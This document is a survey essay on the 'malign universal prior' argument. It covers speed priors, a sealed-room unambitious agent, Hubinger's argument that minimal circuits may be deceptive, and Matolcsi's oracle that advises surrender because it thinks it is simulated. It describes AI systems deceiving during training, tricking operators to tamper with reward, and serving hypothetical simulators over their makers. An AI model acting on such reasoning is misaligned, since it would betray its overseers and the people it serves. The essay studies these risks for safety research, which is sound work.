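Other work on asking for help relies on assumptions that simulators could violate. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The rate of asking and the chance of catastrophe both fade only if the mentor's possible policies are simple enough to learn by ordinary means. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has the agent ask in unfamiliar situations and assumes that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. That assumption could fail at a pivotal decision, which may look much like the many harmless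 ones before it. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) seeks reward and hands control to a mentor when the reward it expects falls too low. It calculates expected reward from its own weighted hypotheses, so simulators with most of the weight could prevent the handover by predicting a high reward.

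## 2019 to 2024: reasoners with limited computing power

The bit counts so far include no penalty for computation. Christiano's simulators depend on this, because life takes a long time to evolve and even longer to understand its own physics. No real predictor can run a program for that long. If a prior penalises slow programs, or a predictor can't run them, the simulators might lose their weight.

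### Penalising running time

In the form Schmidhuber published in 2002, the speed prior of a string is, up to a constant factor, the probability that the following procedure prints it. A coin is tossed until it lands heads. If that takes $i$ tosses, the reference machine may run for at most $2^i$ steps. Each time the machine reads another bit of its program, a coin toss determines the bit and the step limit is halved.

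A program of $\ell$ bits that needs $t$ steps will finish only if $2^i/2^\ell$ is at least $t$, which has a chance of about $2^{-\ell}/t$. The coin must also happen to spell out the program, which has a chance of $2^{-\ell}$. Multiplying the two gives a weight of about $2^{-2\ell}/t$, so Schmidhuber's version counts the length twice and the time once. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove this and propose a version that counts each of them once:

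$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum runs over programs that print $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to do so. In bits, the cost of a program is its length plus $\log_2 t$.

A simulation that needs $10^{20}$ times as many steps as the direct hypothesis therefore loses $\log_2 10^{20}$, or about 66 bits. If its program is 40 bits shorter, it ends up 26 bits behind in the version that counts length once, but 14 bits ahead in Schmidhuber's version, which counts the 40 bits as 80. Both versions rest on the same idea, which gives no reason to choose one over the other.

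A predictor based on $S$ still learns. Its total logarithmic loss on a sequence is at most $\ell + \log_2 t$ for any program that prints the sequence. If the true program takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits, the time adds about 40 bits to the bound after a million bits of data. Filan and colleagues prove that on any sequence a program can compute in polynomial time, the number of errors grows no faster than the logarithm of the sequence's length. Their prior is also computable, unlike the universal prior, although the algorithm they give takes doubly exponential time. (The number $2^{2^n}$ already exceeds $10^{308}$ when $n$ is 10.)

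The time penalty also allows the odds between the direct hypothesis and simulators who copy the data perfectly to change as the record grows, because running times grow with it. Under the universal prior, these odds stay fixed. If the direct hypothesis takes time proportional to $n$ and the simulators take time proportional to $n^2$, the simulators lose about 20 bits relative to the direct hypothesis over the first million observations, even though their copy is perfect. If they always take the same multiple of the direct hypothesis's time, the odds don't change.

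### Why the penalty may favor a cheaper simulation

A penalty on running time also counts against the direct hypothesis, which is slow because it computes an entire universe to extract one observer's data. Simulators who only want to reproduce those data can leave out most of the galaxies, as this example with invented numbers shows.

| | Direct hypothesis | Simulators in a slow universe | Simulators in a fast universe who compute only the observer's surroundings |
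|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,250 bits | 1,230 bits | 1,300 bits |
| Steps | $10^{40}$ | $10^{60}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| Penalty for time | 133 bits | 199 bits | 66 bits |
| Total | 1,383 bits | 1,429 bits | 1,366 bits |

Without the time penalty, the simulators in the slow universe have about a million times the weight of the direct hypothesis. The penalty eliminates their lead, but it puts the simulation that takes little computation ahead instead, which would otherwise be 50 bits behind. It is unclear whether any universe is fast enough to produce simulators in so few steps, since the time they take to evolve also counts.

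A shortcut can save at most the whole time penalty of the direct hypothesis, which is 133 bits here, so it has to come from something short. A program that stated the contents of the observer's brain outright would need gigabytes, by Finney's estimate, and no saving in time could offset that length.

In a forum discussion of the speed prior, one participant, agreeing with Wei Dai, expected the hypothesis that "does science" to dominate. This hypothesis is a small program that reasons its way to the laws of physics, then predicts with whatever approximations its computing power allows. It finds good approximations by thinking about physics, which works better than trying short programs in order. But a program that reasons in order to predict well may have aims of its own, so the original problem returns. Kosoy also thinks that speed priors are vulnerable.

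A time penalty probably doesn't describe what we ought to believe, either. Another forum commenter thought quantum mechanics a likely theory even if simulating it takes more than polynomial time, and physicists don't consider a theory less likely because it is slow to compute. Schmidhuber accepted the opposite conclusion and predicted that events that look random, such as when a neutron decays, follow a short, fast algorithm that nobody has found yet. On the website Serious Science, he described the speed prior as a reasonable way to turn limits on resources into probabilities. His original argument for it was that a Great Programmer who computes all universes would also have limited resources and would choose the fastest method. Someone who adopts the speed prior for that reason has hardly avoided the simulation hypothesis, since the argument is a guess about the simulator's computing resources.

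### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) use a penalty on computation for a narrower purpose in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They design an agent that should eventually have no incentive to gain power over the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. The agent tries to maximize only the rewards in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to zero, so nothing the agent causes outside can increase its reward.

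However, the agent has to believe this, and it learns its beliefs from data. Everything it has seen so far may fit two models of the world, one in which the reward is the number the operator typed and another in which it is the number stored in a certain memory cell. An agent that accepted the second model might trick the operator into leaving and starting a process that later tampers with the cell. Until somebody tampers with the memory, only the prior can favor one model over the other, because the data fit both equally well, just as they fit both the direct hypothesis and accurate simulators.

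Each model is a Turing machine with an unlimited work tape between episodes but only a short tape of $\ell$ cells during an episode. Its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, with $\beta < 1$. If $\beta$ is 1/1,024, each extra cell lowers that weight by 10 bits. A model that simulates only the room during an episode can update the outside world afterward. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards must track those events during the episode, and if this takes 50 more cells, its prior weight falls by 500 bits.

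The main assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during episodes than the true model. "Benign" here means roughly that the rewards in the model don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions caused. Given this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the agent always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. As evidence, they found that programs scoring above the median on a public leaderboard of simple games and control tasks used more memory in larger environments. This is weak support for a claim about models of the whole world.

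The theorem also does not establish when the safe period begins, so simulators who want to influence one pivotal decision could do so before then. They might also do most of their planning between episodes, when memory use is not penalized.

An early version of the design penalised time instead of memory, and Christiano found a way to avoid the penalty. If the true physics takes $10^{15}$ steps and each step multiplies a model's weight by 0.999, the penalty is more than a trillion bits. But that version didn't count the time spent writing out a model's description, so a short program could compute the response to every possible sequence of actions in the first $N$ episodes, store the answers in a table, and supply the table as a very fast model. This takes only a few extra bits, plus enough to specify $N$. By Christiano's reckoning, the penalty would start to matter only after more episodes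 than any program of a trillion bits could count to before stopping. Cohen conceded the point and put the chance that simulators dominated that version at one in five, which he called very high for all practical purposes.

Cohen was also optimistic because the agent plans with its single most probable model instead of averaging over all of them, so hostile hypotheses that together hold a tenth of the weight can't combine their influence. Christiano doubted this would help, because the most probable model might itself contain simulators.

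### Fast programs that search for other programs

Even a prior that charged for every step might not exclude programs with hidden aims. Such a program has to keep checking whether the moment to act has come, and this takes time that an honest program saves. Christiano had therefore asked whether the fastest program for a task is always free of deception. Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that it isn't. He measures computation by the size of a circuit, which is a fixed network of logic gates, and calls a program deceptive if it behaves well in training and then fails in a harmful way. The construction has four steps:

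1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that performs well enough on average first searches for a policy and then runs it. A possible example is classifying an image after seeing some labelled ones, where the quickest method may be to train a model on the spot.
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Join the tasks into one large task, which begins in any of the original ones and never moves to another.
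4. A circuit performs well enough on the large task exactly when it does so on average over the original ones. The smallest such circuit is therefore the same as before, and it still runs the deceptive policy on the bad task.

One reader noticed that the last two steps don't depend on search or deception, because they turn any property of the smallest circuit for a set of tasks into a property of the smallest circuit for a single task. The argument therefore depends entirely on the assumption in the first two steps. The justification for that assumption is that the quickest search for a policy doesn't find the policy that runs fastest. For instance, a quick search might find a simple policy, and the simplest policies may be deceptive.

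Another reader asked why the smallest circuit would search when it could contain the right policy from the start. People train models because they can't write the finished program directly, but that difficulty doesn't apply to the smallest circuit. Hubinger answered that a table of ready-made answers grows with the number of problems, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. He thought it would be hard to beat a method that moves downhill step by step for finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The reader agreed that a table would do worse there but expected a collection of direct shortcuts to beat general learning. I think the objection is good, and nobody has exhibited a set of tasks that meets the assumption.

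According to *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, if Hubinger is right, a strong time penalty might prevent the extra thinking that deception requires, but a fast learner tends to choose simple solutions, which brings back the simplicity prior inside the learner. Simulators could regain influence the same way, but only if the inner search has enough computing power to consider them.

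### Christiano on the prior of neural networks

In 2020 Christiano extended his worry about the universal prior to neural networks. Training a network favors some ways of generalizing over others, which gives the network an implicit prior. He called this prior "wrong" because it doesn't match what we would believe on reflection.

A broad prior can contain a good explanation either directly, as a program that computes it, or indirectly, as a program that first reasons its way to a better prior and then uses that prior. In the universal prior, the simulators provide the indirect explanation, and the anthropic update is part of what makes their prior better. Christiano thought a network could similarly contain a learned process that pursues a goal and predicts well because good predictions serve that goal.

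He saw two dangers. Such a process might predict well only until nobody could check its predictions. The network's prior might also favor agents with simple goals over helpful agents trying to answer the harder questions people care about. He thought it unclear how serious either danger was in practice, but considered both large obstacles in theory.

Christiano's preferred remedy was to give the system a prior good enough that nothing inside it could do better. He saw no reason for a system with such a prior to infer that the world is the dream of a rational agent, because the agent wouldn't give the real world a higher probability than the prior already does. Simulators therefore gain weight only to the extent that they predict better than the prior that contains them. In the comments he added that most people like us are in simulations if we simply count people, but that the answer is unclear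 under a more realistic weighting. He didn't measure how much room for improvement a trained network leaves, and his case for networks rests on an analogy with the universal prior.

### Can simulators predict a prior they cannot compute?

Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI safety, began his August 2022 post with the intuition that the universal prior isn't especially malign. He expected the few universes simple enough to favor manipulators to be far outnumbered by the complicated ones they would have to influence. After roughly estimating the program lengths on each side, he became about 85 per cent confident that the prior is malign. His main reservation was that a clever way of writing physical laws around an observer might shorten the direct hypothesis. But *Malign Prior Arguments* lists the post under a title that includes "It's not a big deal."

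Two years later nostalgebraist gave a more detailed reason why the argument may not carry over to real predictors. The argument assumes that simulators search for worlds where someone uses the universal prior. If people there use the exact prior, their world is uncomputable and no program can simulate it, so the simulators can't work out how to use their influence over the prior. If their world is computable, they must be using something else, presumably a method that works in practice, and practical methods favor fast programs. The simulators' own universe is a slow program, so such methods give it little weight, and the simulators can't influence these predictors even though they can work out what they do.

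Simulating the predictor also leads to a loop. The simulators matter only if the predictor runs their universe, so to simulate the predictor they must also simulate their own universe inside it, including all the galaxies irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose this takes 1,000 steps for every step it reproduces. After a trillion steps, they have reproduced only the first billion steps of their own history. They therefore learn which of their actions the predictor reads long after they have performed it. nostalgebraist allowed that they might infer the answer instead of simulating it, but they would then have to forecast the distant future of another world.

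One commenter replied with the example of ten experts advising a government. An expert can guess how the officials decide whom to trust, and exploit this, without copying the government and hiring nine more experts. The simulators likewise need only a more efficient method than the predictor's. Such a method often exists, because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in speed. The commenter conceded that none would exist if the predictor already made the best possible use of its computing power.

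Another commenter imagined several people trying to find the volume of a pyramid, each with different measurements. A good geometer who knows the others' measurements can tell which of them will succeed without modelling their minds. Simulators might reason the same way about what civilizations in general would do. These replies show that the loop isn't fatal, because one can often predict how a search will turn out without repeating it. But simulators would have to predict accurately enough to copy a long record bit by bit before they had any influence, and the replies don't show that they could.

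nostalgebraist also wondered why simulators would create a hazard that threatens everyone who reasons about where they are, themselves included. A reply was that the victims would be naive predictors, which find the most probable explanation of their data and act on it without asking whether someone arranged for it to be the most probable. More careful reasoners could ignore the manipulation. The two largely agreed that there might be few naive predictors worth the trouble.

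### A coarser approximation at each level

The usual defence of the argument is that simulators would approximate the universal prior well, so we may as well treat their approximation as exact. nostalgebraist objected that the approximation contains simulators of its own, who use a still coarser approximation, and so on. Small errors can have large effects. For example, air has very little viscosity, but ignoring it gives badly wrong values for the forces on a wing, because viscosity creates a thin layer along the surface that wouldn't otherwise exist.

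A simple model shows what is at stake. Let each level add an error of 1 per cent and also pass on a fraction $r$ of the error from the level below. If $r$ is one half, the total never exceeds 2 per cent:

$$1\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\% + \tfrac{1}{4}\% + \dots = 2\%.$$

If $r$ is 1, the error reaches 100 per cent after 100 levels, and the top level gives no information about what it is meant to predict.

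The best evidence that $r$ is small comes from games. A chess program has to consider what its opponent thinks it will do, and so on without end. The commenter who had described the ten experts pointed out that such programs play well even if they treat moves beyond a certain depth as random. This makes it reasonable to start by assuming that errors shrink, but a chess program doesn't have to deal with a universe whose inhabitants are trying to manipulate it.

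The discussion also covered reflective oracles, which let predictors reason about predictors like themselves. If someone reads a prediction of their next bit and always does the opposite, the only consistent prediction is a fair coin toss. One commenter suspected that any message the simulators tried to send would turn into this kind of noise. Another replied that not every case is so extreme. If there are $2^{100}$ possible actions and only two of them are consistent with being predicted, the prediction still conveys 99 bits. Neither had a formal model of simulators sending a message, so the question remains open.

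### Running a simulator and reasoning about one

A predictor that runs programs for a limited time gives exactly zero weight to any program it can't run long enough to get output. One commenter made this point about programs whose inhabitants leave messages for whoever reads them. No computer on Earth could run such a program long enough for its inhabitants to evolve, so they would have no effect on this kind of predictor, though they could affect one in a universe with vastly more computing power. This is a convincing reason not to worry about such inhabitants influencing predictors that work by running programs.

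A predictor can also give weight to a hypothesis it can't run. Physicists believe theories whose consequences for a whole galaxy they could never compute, and people have reasoned about simulators without simulating any. Even with limited computing power, a powerful AI that tried to explain its observations might follow Christiano's argument and conclude that simulators probably produce its data.

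Limits on the AI's computing power would also limit what the simulators gain. Suppose the AI gives a 90 per cent probability to being in a simulation and 10 per cent to the direct hypothesis, which predicts the true report. It expects the simulators to send a false report but can't tell which of 1,024 equally likely ones they would choose. Each false report then gets a probability of less than 0.1 per cent, while the true report gets 10 per cent and is still by far the most likely. The AI has become much less certain, but the simulators can steer it towards a particular false report only if it can work out which one they want it to believe. One commenter noted that the simulators have more control when the AI reasons better.

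So computing limits protect weak predictors and, to a lesser extent, predictors that can reason only vaguely about simulators. They don't protect a predictor that can deduce the message, unless it can also see that it should ignore the message.

### Do trained predictors resemble the universal prior?

For actual AI systems, a lot depends on whether training produces anything like the universal prior. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* mentions the simplicity bias of learning machines, but "simple" has a different meaning for networks. According to one forum writer, they favor functions that vary slowly as the input changes. The Game of Life has very short rules, yet changing one cell can change everything that follows. A preference for slowly varying functions therefore differs from the one simulators need, which is for short programs that run for a long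 time. Someone replying to Hubinger adds that standard training fixes a network's time and memory in advance and favors small connection strengths, so it doesn't select for the smallest circuit either.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, bounds the errors of a predictor that comes close to the universal prior on average, but it doesn't establish that any trained network does. Even if one did, its average accuracy would reveal almost nothing about simulators. If a network makes a billion predictions and loses 10 extra bits on the one that matters most, its average loss rises by a hundred-millionth of a bit, which no ordinary test would detect. Good average performance therefore can't show that a network is free of the problem.

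*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that computable approximations to the universal prior don't always converge as data accumulate. Two reasoners who approximate the prior in different ways could therefore go on disagreeing however much data they share. Neth argues that this brings two common defences of the prior into conflict. People often answer the worry about the choice of reference machine by saying that different universal priors converge, and the worry about uncomputability by saying that computable approximations exist.

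## 2024: the probability of being simulated and its weight in a decision

A reasoner can conclude that it is probably in a simulation without using the universal prior. David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* (November 2024) argues that this conclusion is enough to cause the trouble Christiano described, and that the discussion of program lengths had mostly been a distraction. He also thought most of the trouble would go away if people weighed each possible situation by its stakes as well as its probability.

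### An honest oracle

Matolcsi imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent oracle, which honestly predicts the most likely observable result of a decision. A neighboring alien civilization demands territory. People ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis, both if they go to war and if they give in. By any ordinary calculation they would win the war, and the demands are unjust, so war should come out ahead. The oracle reasons differently:

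1. A simulation containing only the oracle and its observations takes little computing power. There may be millions of these for every real oracle facing such a decision, so by Bostrom's reasoning it is probably in one.
2. A natural purpose for such simulations is anthropic capture, which here means influencing real oracles that reason this way.
3. Human values look unusual among civilizations and the aliens' values look more common, so the simulators probably want the aliens to gain.
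4. The simulators will therefore show it an approving President if it recommends giving in, and a disapproving one if it recommends war.

The oracle answers that giving in is more likely to satisfy the President.

Several commenters doubted the third step, because the oracle seems to learn nothing about what the simulators want from being in a simulation. Matolcsi expected a superintelligence to work out at least a little about what they want. He added that all simulators share an interest in people handing power to an AI that estimates what the various simulators want and serves a mixture of those goals.

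A little can be enough. Let $h$ be the oracle's probability of being in a simulation run to manipulate it, $f$ the probability that those simulators favor giving in, and $\Delta$ the lead that war has by ordinary calculation. Giving in gets the higher probability when

$$h\,(2f-1) > (1-h)\,\Delta.$$

Suppose the President would ordinarily be 90 per cent likely to approve of war and 40 per cent likely to approve of giving in, so that $\Delta$ is 0.5. If $h$ is 0.9, the oracle recommends giving in when $f$ exceeds about 53 per cent. If $h$ is 0.5, $f$ must exceed 75 per cent. If $h$ is one third or less, the oracle recommends war however sure it is of the simulators' wishes.

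So the result depends heavily on $h$, which may be much smaller than the probability of being in a simulation at all. Simulators who only want to study history would presumably let the President react naturally. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), Matolcsi argues that simulated people vastly outnumber real ones at turning points in history, even if there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that an advanced civilization spends a billionth of its resources on simulating them. Rough figures support this claim. Human brains use about 160 billion watts in total, the Sun gives off about $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, and a millennium is a ten-millionth of the Sun's lifetime. Real people living through a decisive millennium therefore use about $4 \times 10^{-23}$ of one star's lifetime energy, while the simulations use an expected $10^{-18}$. If a simulated mind needs no more energy than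 a brain, that is about 25,000 simulated people for each real one.

This supports the first step but doesn't show why anyone runs the simulations. The oracle's answer depends on most of its simulations existing to influence it, and Matolcsi told a commenter that he had low confidence in this.

### Many simulations or one that is easy to describe

Counting simulations works only if the numbers are finite. In an infinite universe there may be infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, and we can't say which are more common without assigning weights to them. The universal prior is one way to do this. Matolcsi finds it strange to give some moments more weight because they are easier to locate, but he adopts the rule for lack of a better one and matches his argument to Christiano's. The numbers in this table are invented.

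| | Counting simulations | Universal prior |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators' universe | large, with a lot of computing power | short to describe |
| Simulations for each real case | a million | one |
| Weight of each simulation, relative to the real case | 1 | about a million, because its description is 20 bits shorter |
| Odds of being simulated | a million to one | a million to one |

As far as Matolcsi can tell, the two arguments are otherwise the same, so he thinks it doesn't matter whether civilizations can arise in very short programs. If they can't, the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations instead.

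That is true for a reasoner who counts observers, but under the universal prior extra copies may add no weight, as in the serial-number example. Wyeth made the same objection in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, denying that running a trillion simulations multiplies a civilization's weight by a trillion. Matolcsi has shown that the argument works without the universal prior, but he hasn't shown that someone who uses that prior can skip counting bits.

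### Different beliefs and different stakes

The oracle's users get a bad result partly because its beliefs differ from theirs. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to influence an oracle. From his point of view, his existence is good evidence against a simulation that contains only the oracle. The oracle agrees that his existence would be good evidence, but does not take it as given that he exists.

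If the people shared the oracle's beliefs, taking its advice might be reasonable. People who thought they were probably in a simulation, and that the simulators would reward them for giving in, might well want to give in.

One could build the oracle to assume that the people around it are as real as it is. Matolcsi doesn't think this would be enough, because simulating everyone on Earth would still take few resources compared with what influence over a universe would bring. He thinks the larger mistake was asking for a probability at all. If the crisis is real, the decision determines who controls a large region of space for the rest of its history, while in a simulation it affects only the small share of resources the simulators have set aside.

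Suppose there are a million simulations for one real case, and the stakes are a trillion times larger in the real case.

| | Cases | At stake in each | Total at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,000,000 | 1 | $10^6$ |
| Real | 1 | $10^{12}$ | $10^{12}$ |

The people can't tell which case they are in, so they make the same choice in all of them. Going to war loses at most a million units across all the simulations and gains a trillion in the real case. Although the real case has a probability of only about one in a million, the gain there is at least a million times the total loss in the simulations. The real case determines the choice whenever the ratio of its stakes to those of one simulation is larger than the number of simulations.

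Matolcsi applies this to himself. While writing the post, he thought he was probably in a short simulation of someone writing about simulations, and that there was a decent chance he would see a message of thanks in the sky at the end. He still wouldn't have taken a \$100 bet that the message would appear, because he could do nothing with the money in a simulation that was about to stop.

Simulators could respond by offering larger rewards. To outweigh the real case, which is worth a trillion units, they would have to give each of the million simulated groups more than a million units. Matolcsi regards accepting such an offer as a fair deal. Simulators could offer much less if the weight came from a short description. A single simulation with a million times the weight of the real case would need to offer only slightly more than a million units in total. Whether accepting that offer is a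 good trade depends on whether the simulation deserves its extra weight. A commenter on Wyeth's post worried that if a prior gives too much weight to universes that are a few bits simpler, their inhabitants can persuade whoever uses it to trade a whole universe for a small share of theirs.

Weighing by stakes therefore doesn't remove the need for a good prior. One commenter pointed out to Matolcsi that anyone who calculates expected values still has to assign weights to worlds. Matolcsi replied that even with an objectively correct prior, simulators could manipulate raw probabilities in a way that wouldn't work on expected values.

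He has since moved closer to the commenter's view. In his 2026 post he declines to give a probability of being in a simulation. The odds at which he would bet don't define one, because even a clearly good prize, such as a happy planet appearing far away, makes the bet worth different amounts depending on whether it appears inside or outside the simulation. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), he treats the weights of worlds as a value judgment, like the rest of his morality. He spreads his concern over many ways of weighting worlds and limits how much each can contribute. A weighting with a 2 per cent share of his concern can never contribute more than 2 per cent, however much someone promises him. He also refuses to care more about a place because its inhabitants have made it easier to describe.

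This blocks the easy bargain. It also makes the weight of a simulation depend on what Matolcsi cares about, and he worries that he could adjust the weights until every puzzle came out the way he wanted.

### Goals for which the real case matters more

The trillion in the example comes from a goal that values a good outcome for a galaxy far more than the same outcome for a single planet. Matolcsi says his whole theory assumes such a goal. Other goals give different results when there are a million simulations for each real case.

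| What the reasoner wants | Value at stake in the real case, relative to one simulation | What governs the choice |
|---|---|---|
| As many good lives as possible | $10^{12}$ | the real case |
| The same, but with no added value beyond 1,000 units | 1,000 | the simulations |
| Pleasant experiences for itself | about 1 | the simulations |
| One finite calculation, completed anywhere | 1 | the simulations |
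| Correct predictions of its own observations | 1 | the simulations |

The rogue AI in Nelson's 2007 proposal has this calculation as its goal, and the table shows why he chose it. An AI with modest or self-centred goals is easy to capture, but one that wants as much of the universe as possible is hard to capture unless the simulators can reward it outside the simulation.

Matolcsi admits that he has no good answer for selfish people. He suspects that caring about "this me" and no other copy is incoherent. A person could coherently care about other beings in proportion to their similarity to himself, but those beings would include his million simulated copies.

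The last row shows the oracle's own goal. Its users may care about the whole galaxy, but the oracle aims only to predict correctly wherever it is, so its goal gives the real case no extra weight. One commenter proposed building an oracle that tries to give accurate answers to its makers in the real world and doesn't care how well it does in simulations. Its makers would then face Taylor's difficulty, because they would have to specify which cases matter before the oracle had learned anything. Matolcsi conceded that nobody knows how to build even the honest oracle in his story, and he expected none of this to matter in practice in the near future.

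### An AI that has to learn its goal

Vanessa Kosoy had already described the idea of weighing by stakes, and its main weakness, in the forum thread on Christiano's 2016 post. She thought the problem was worse than Christiano believed, because it didn't require an AI to use the universal prior. Any realistic AI has to reason abstractly about a world more complex than itself, which can be enough for it to conclude that a distant superintelligence is probably simulating it.

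Updateless decision theory, which Dai had adopted in place of UDASSA, seems to help. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best on average across its prior, whatever it later observes. Since its copies outside the simulation have far more influence than those inside, the agent behaves as if it were outside. Kosoy added that ordinary expected value gives the same answer when much less is at stake in the simulations, so the full theory isn't necessary for this.

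This works for an AI that already knows what it values, but an AI that has to learn its goal by watching people is open to the attack Yudkowsky described, in which the simulators decide what those people want. Kosoy called the superintelligence running the simulation Mu, and the simulated person the AI learns from a "muman", who looks human but wants what Mu wants.

The stakes no longer protect such an AI, because its learned goal may also concern the real universe. In this example, which again uses invented numbers, the AI knows that the copy outside will follow the same policy it chooses.

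| | AI that knows its goal | AI that infers its goal from a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the simulation hypothesis, relative to the direct hypothesis | $10^6$ | $10^6$ |
| At stake if the simulation hypothesis is true | 1 | $10^{12}$ |
| At stake if the direct hypothesis is true | $10^{12}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Hypothesis that governs the choice | direct | simulation |

In the right-hand column, the simulation hypothesis includes the claim that the AI's true task is to use our universe for Mu's purposes. That task is as large as the one the real teacher has in mind, so the stakes cancel and only the weights are left. (The comparison also assumes a common unit for two different goals, and nobody has an agreed way to choose one.)

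A reader of the thread asked why the AI couldn't act as though it were outside a simulation while it learned. Its simulated copies would then learn false values, but the real AI would learn the right ones. The reader accepted the reply that someone would first have to define formally which hypotheses count as simulations, and nobody knows how. This is a serious obstacle, because a program that prints the AI's data doesn't indicate whether it contains simulators. Any simple test would probably miss Taylor's zoos, which are real planets with real people on them.

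Christiano agreed with Kosoy about updateless decision theory. He wrote that it fixes some possible problems, but that every credible proposal for recovering a person's goals still relies on something like the universal prior. He also agreed that, for now, the problem was likely to be a "deal-breaker" for attempts to analyze any AI formally. He was less sure that they agreed on how severe the problem was or how likely it was to disappear with a better understanding of the subject.

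### Whether a decision theory can correct skewed beliefs

The question came up again in 2025, in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. One commenter thought the malign prior was mainly a problem of decision theory, because simulators copy an agent's observations only if they expect to influence it. An agent that would ignore them gives them no reason to simulate it, so once it adopts that policy, it should give almost no probability to being in their simulation.

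Another commenter asked where the agent would get this description of its situation. To reason about who is predicting it and what they want, the agent needs a model of the world, and that model comes from its prior. Hostile hypotheses don't look hostile to the agent, which may only find that its model predicts disaster from nearly every available action. It can't decide to ignore the hostile hypotheses, because it would first have to identify them, and its beliefs about which ones are hostile come from the same prior.

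The advocate of decision theory answered that an agent's model includes itself, so its policy affects which worlds it should expect to be in. He tried to formalize this but couldn't explain precisely what it would mean for the agent to ignore the simulators, since no one has a finished theory of the logical consequences of a choice. The sceptic has the better argument. A policy of refusal can discourage simulators only if the agent already correctly understands that they react to its policy. It doesn't help a pure predictor, which has no policy.

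Wyeth saw less danger for an agent that considers only what its actions cause. He wrote that it makes concessions only to the universe it believes it is in, and should learn from experience if that belief is wrong. The commenter who had warned of bad bargains replied that such an agent would also obey if it thought that 99.9 per cent of its copies were in simulations that reward obedience. Wyeth answered that it would start to learn as soon as a promised reward failed to arrive, though threats could work for longer because an obedient agent never tests them. But if the simulators asked for something irreversible, such as handing over all power, the agent would learn the truth too late.

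Wyeth is more worried about agents that are updateless from the start. In his example from *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025), a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor offers the agent \$10. If it lands heads, the predictor pays \$1,000, but only if the agent would have refused the \$10. Refusing earns \$500 on average, compared with \$5 for accepting, so an updateless agent refuses. It does so even after seeing the coin land tails, giving up real money for the sake of a world in which the coin landed heads.

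An agent whose prior covers all computable universes may make the same kind of sacrifice for any of them, including those its builders know are not their own. Wyeth calls this a tax and considers updateless decision theory "malign in about the same sense" as the universal prior. He would rather build agents that keep updating at least until they know as much as we do. The updateless agent proposed as a remedy resists Matolcsi's simulators because it cares about the consequences in every universe its prior allows, and for the same reason it will make concessions to simulators with enough weight in that prior.

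*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* raises a similar worry, that an updateless agent with a broad prior might never learn because it would obey commands from "imaginary Gods". A reader replied that ordinary agents can have the same problem. Someone convinced from the start that a God who never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples will avoid apples all their life, whatever they observe. The reader thought a reasonable prior might solve the problem for both kinds of agent.

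*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* also suggests a compromise. At each step the agent reasons updatelessly, but from the beliefs it would hold after updating on its observations up to some earlier point, and that point moves forward without limit. The agent can still keep some bargains with worlds it might have been in, but it eventually updates on each observation about the world it is in. This would stop it from making sacrifices for universes that its observations have ruled out. It wouldn't help against simulators who have copied those observations perfectly, because the data up to any such point don't change the odds between the simulation hypothesis and the direct hypothesis.

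## 2021 to 2026: the cost of specifying which observer one is

Decision theory may change how an agent responds to simulators, but not how much weight they have. If simulators who copy the data accurately start with more weight than the direct hypothesis, ordinary observations never reduce that advantage. Vanessa Kosoy thinks most of it comes from the pointer, which specifies where in a universe to read the observations. The laws of physics apply equally to everything in a universe, so a reasoner who knows them perfectly still needs extra bits to specify which part of the universe it is.

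She made this diagnosis in a review of Mark Xu's 2020 post. Xu had partly blamed the universal prior's odd notion of simplicity, and thought the problem might not matter in practice because the prior is so hard to compute. Kosoy expected the same attack to work against any AI that meets three conditions:

1. It prefers simple explanations.
2. It is a Cartesian agent, so its hypotheses are about its own stream of observations and actions.
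3. It reasons well enough to study what Kosoy calls metacosmology, meaning which simple universes produce intelligent life and what the civilizations there tend to want.

Kosoy thinks every powerful agent needs a preference for simplicity. Relying on an AI's inability to study metacosmology is dangerous, because that protection disappears once the AI becomes more capable. She concludes that a reliable defence probably requires giving up the Cartesian form of the hypotheses.

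### A summoned being asks why it is itself

Kosoy's review tells a story about a world called Bayaria, where seven wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence, called the Holy One, to repair a weakness in their cosmos. It wakes with no memories and a strong desire to help whoever summoned it. It soon understands Bayaria's physics far better than the local scholars, and the repair looks easy. But it can't explain why it is the Holy One rather than one of the wizards, a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea.

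The Holy One can't answer this from physics, so it turns to metacosmology. It discovers that many simple universes contain civilizations that would want to simulate a world like Bayaria from the Holy One's point of view. These civilizations would write its observations into the simplest physical features they can control, so that it would conclude it was in their simulation. The Holy One does conclude this, decides that the simulators are the ones who really summoned it, and sets out to give them what they want.

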